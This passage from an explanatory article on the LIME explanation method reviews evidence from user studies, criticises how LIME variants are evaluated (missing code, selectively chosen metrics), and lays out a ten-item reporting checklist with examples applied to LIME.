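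Users' ratings of an explanation are not a reliable measure of how well they understand the model. Hase and Bansal's students gave LIME the highest average rating on both datasets, but it did not clearly improve their predictions on reviews, and higher ratings did not reliably go with correct predictions. In *Mind the XAI Gap* (2025), users rated the practical quality of LIME's output at −0.16, close to neutral, and that of the paper's own language-model explanations at 1.00. They found the written explanations easier and clearer, but that doesn't show that they understood the model better.

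### How good is the evidence for the variants?

The evidence for LIME's variants is generally weaker than the evidence for LIME itself. Code was missing for about half of the variants that Knab and colleagues surveyed, and many papers compared their own variant only with the original LIME. Papers that included another variant often chose S-LIME or BayLIME, whose code is available, so a method's inclusion in these comparisons may depend on how easy it is to run.

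Knab and colleagues also criticise papers for choosing measures that confirm their claims. If a variant is no better than LIME and has an even chance of beating it on each of five independent measures, it will win on at least one of them 97% of the time. The choice of measure matters in practice. Sarpong and Commey report a finding by Tomsett and colleagues that common measures of faithfulness agree poorly and that the best method on one is often the worst on another.

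Later comparisons can overturn earlier results. For example, tests of EAGLE overturned a result on UnRAvEL's stability. User studies of LIME variants have no standard procedure. Some let people work with the explanations, while others only ask them to pick the best one. The BayesLIME user study left out the method's credible intervals.

### What should a paper report?

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, though they don't present it as an agreed standard. The right-hand column of the table applies each item to LIME.

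| What to state | Example for LIME |
|---|---|
| The model, its training and the output explained | Probability or logit, and for which class |
| What counts as a feature, and how the chart displays it | Superpixel algorithm or bins, and whether negative coefficients appear |
| The reference | Fill colour or placeholder word |
| The distribution of altered inputs | Independent columns or realistic rows |
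| The sampling design | How the program draws masks, and how many |
| Which mathematical guarantees hold | Whether the constant and coefficients add up to the prediction |
| Approximation error and randomness | Random seeds and variation between runs |
| A sanity check | Whether the explanation changes after scrambling the model's parameters |
| A measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Deletion score, and the effect of small changes to the input |
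| Known failures that may apply | Correlated columns |

The list covers most of the choices that change LIME's coefficients but omits the kernel width and the ridge penalty, which authors should add. The sanity check requires access to the model's parameters or the ability to retrain it on shuffled labels, so an outside auditor who can only query a bank's model could not run it. The ten items do not include a test with users, although Sarpong and Commey say that tests with experts on real tasks are often the most relevant to decisions.
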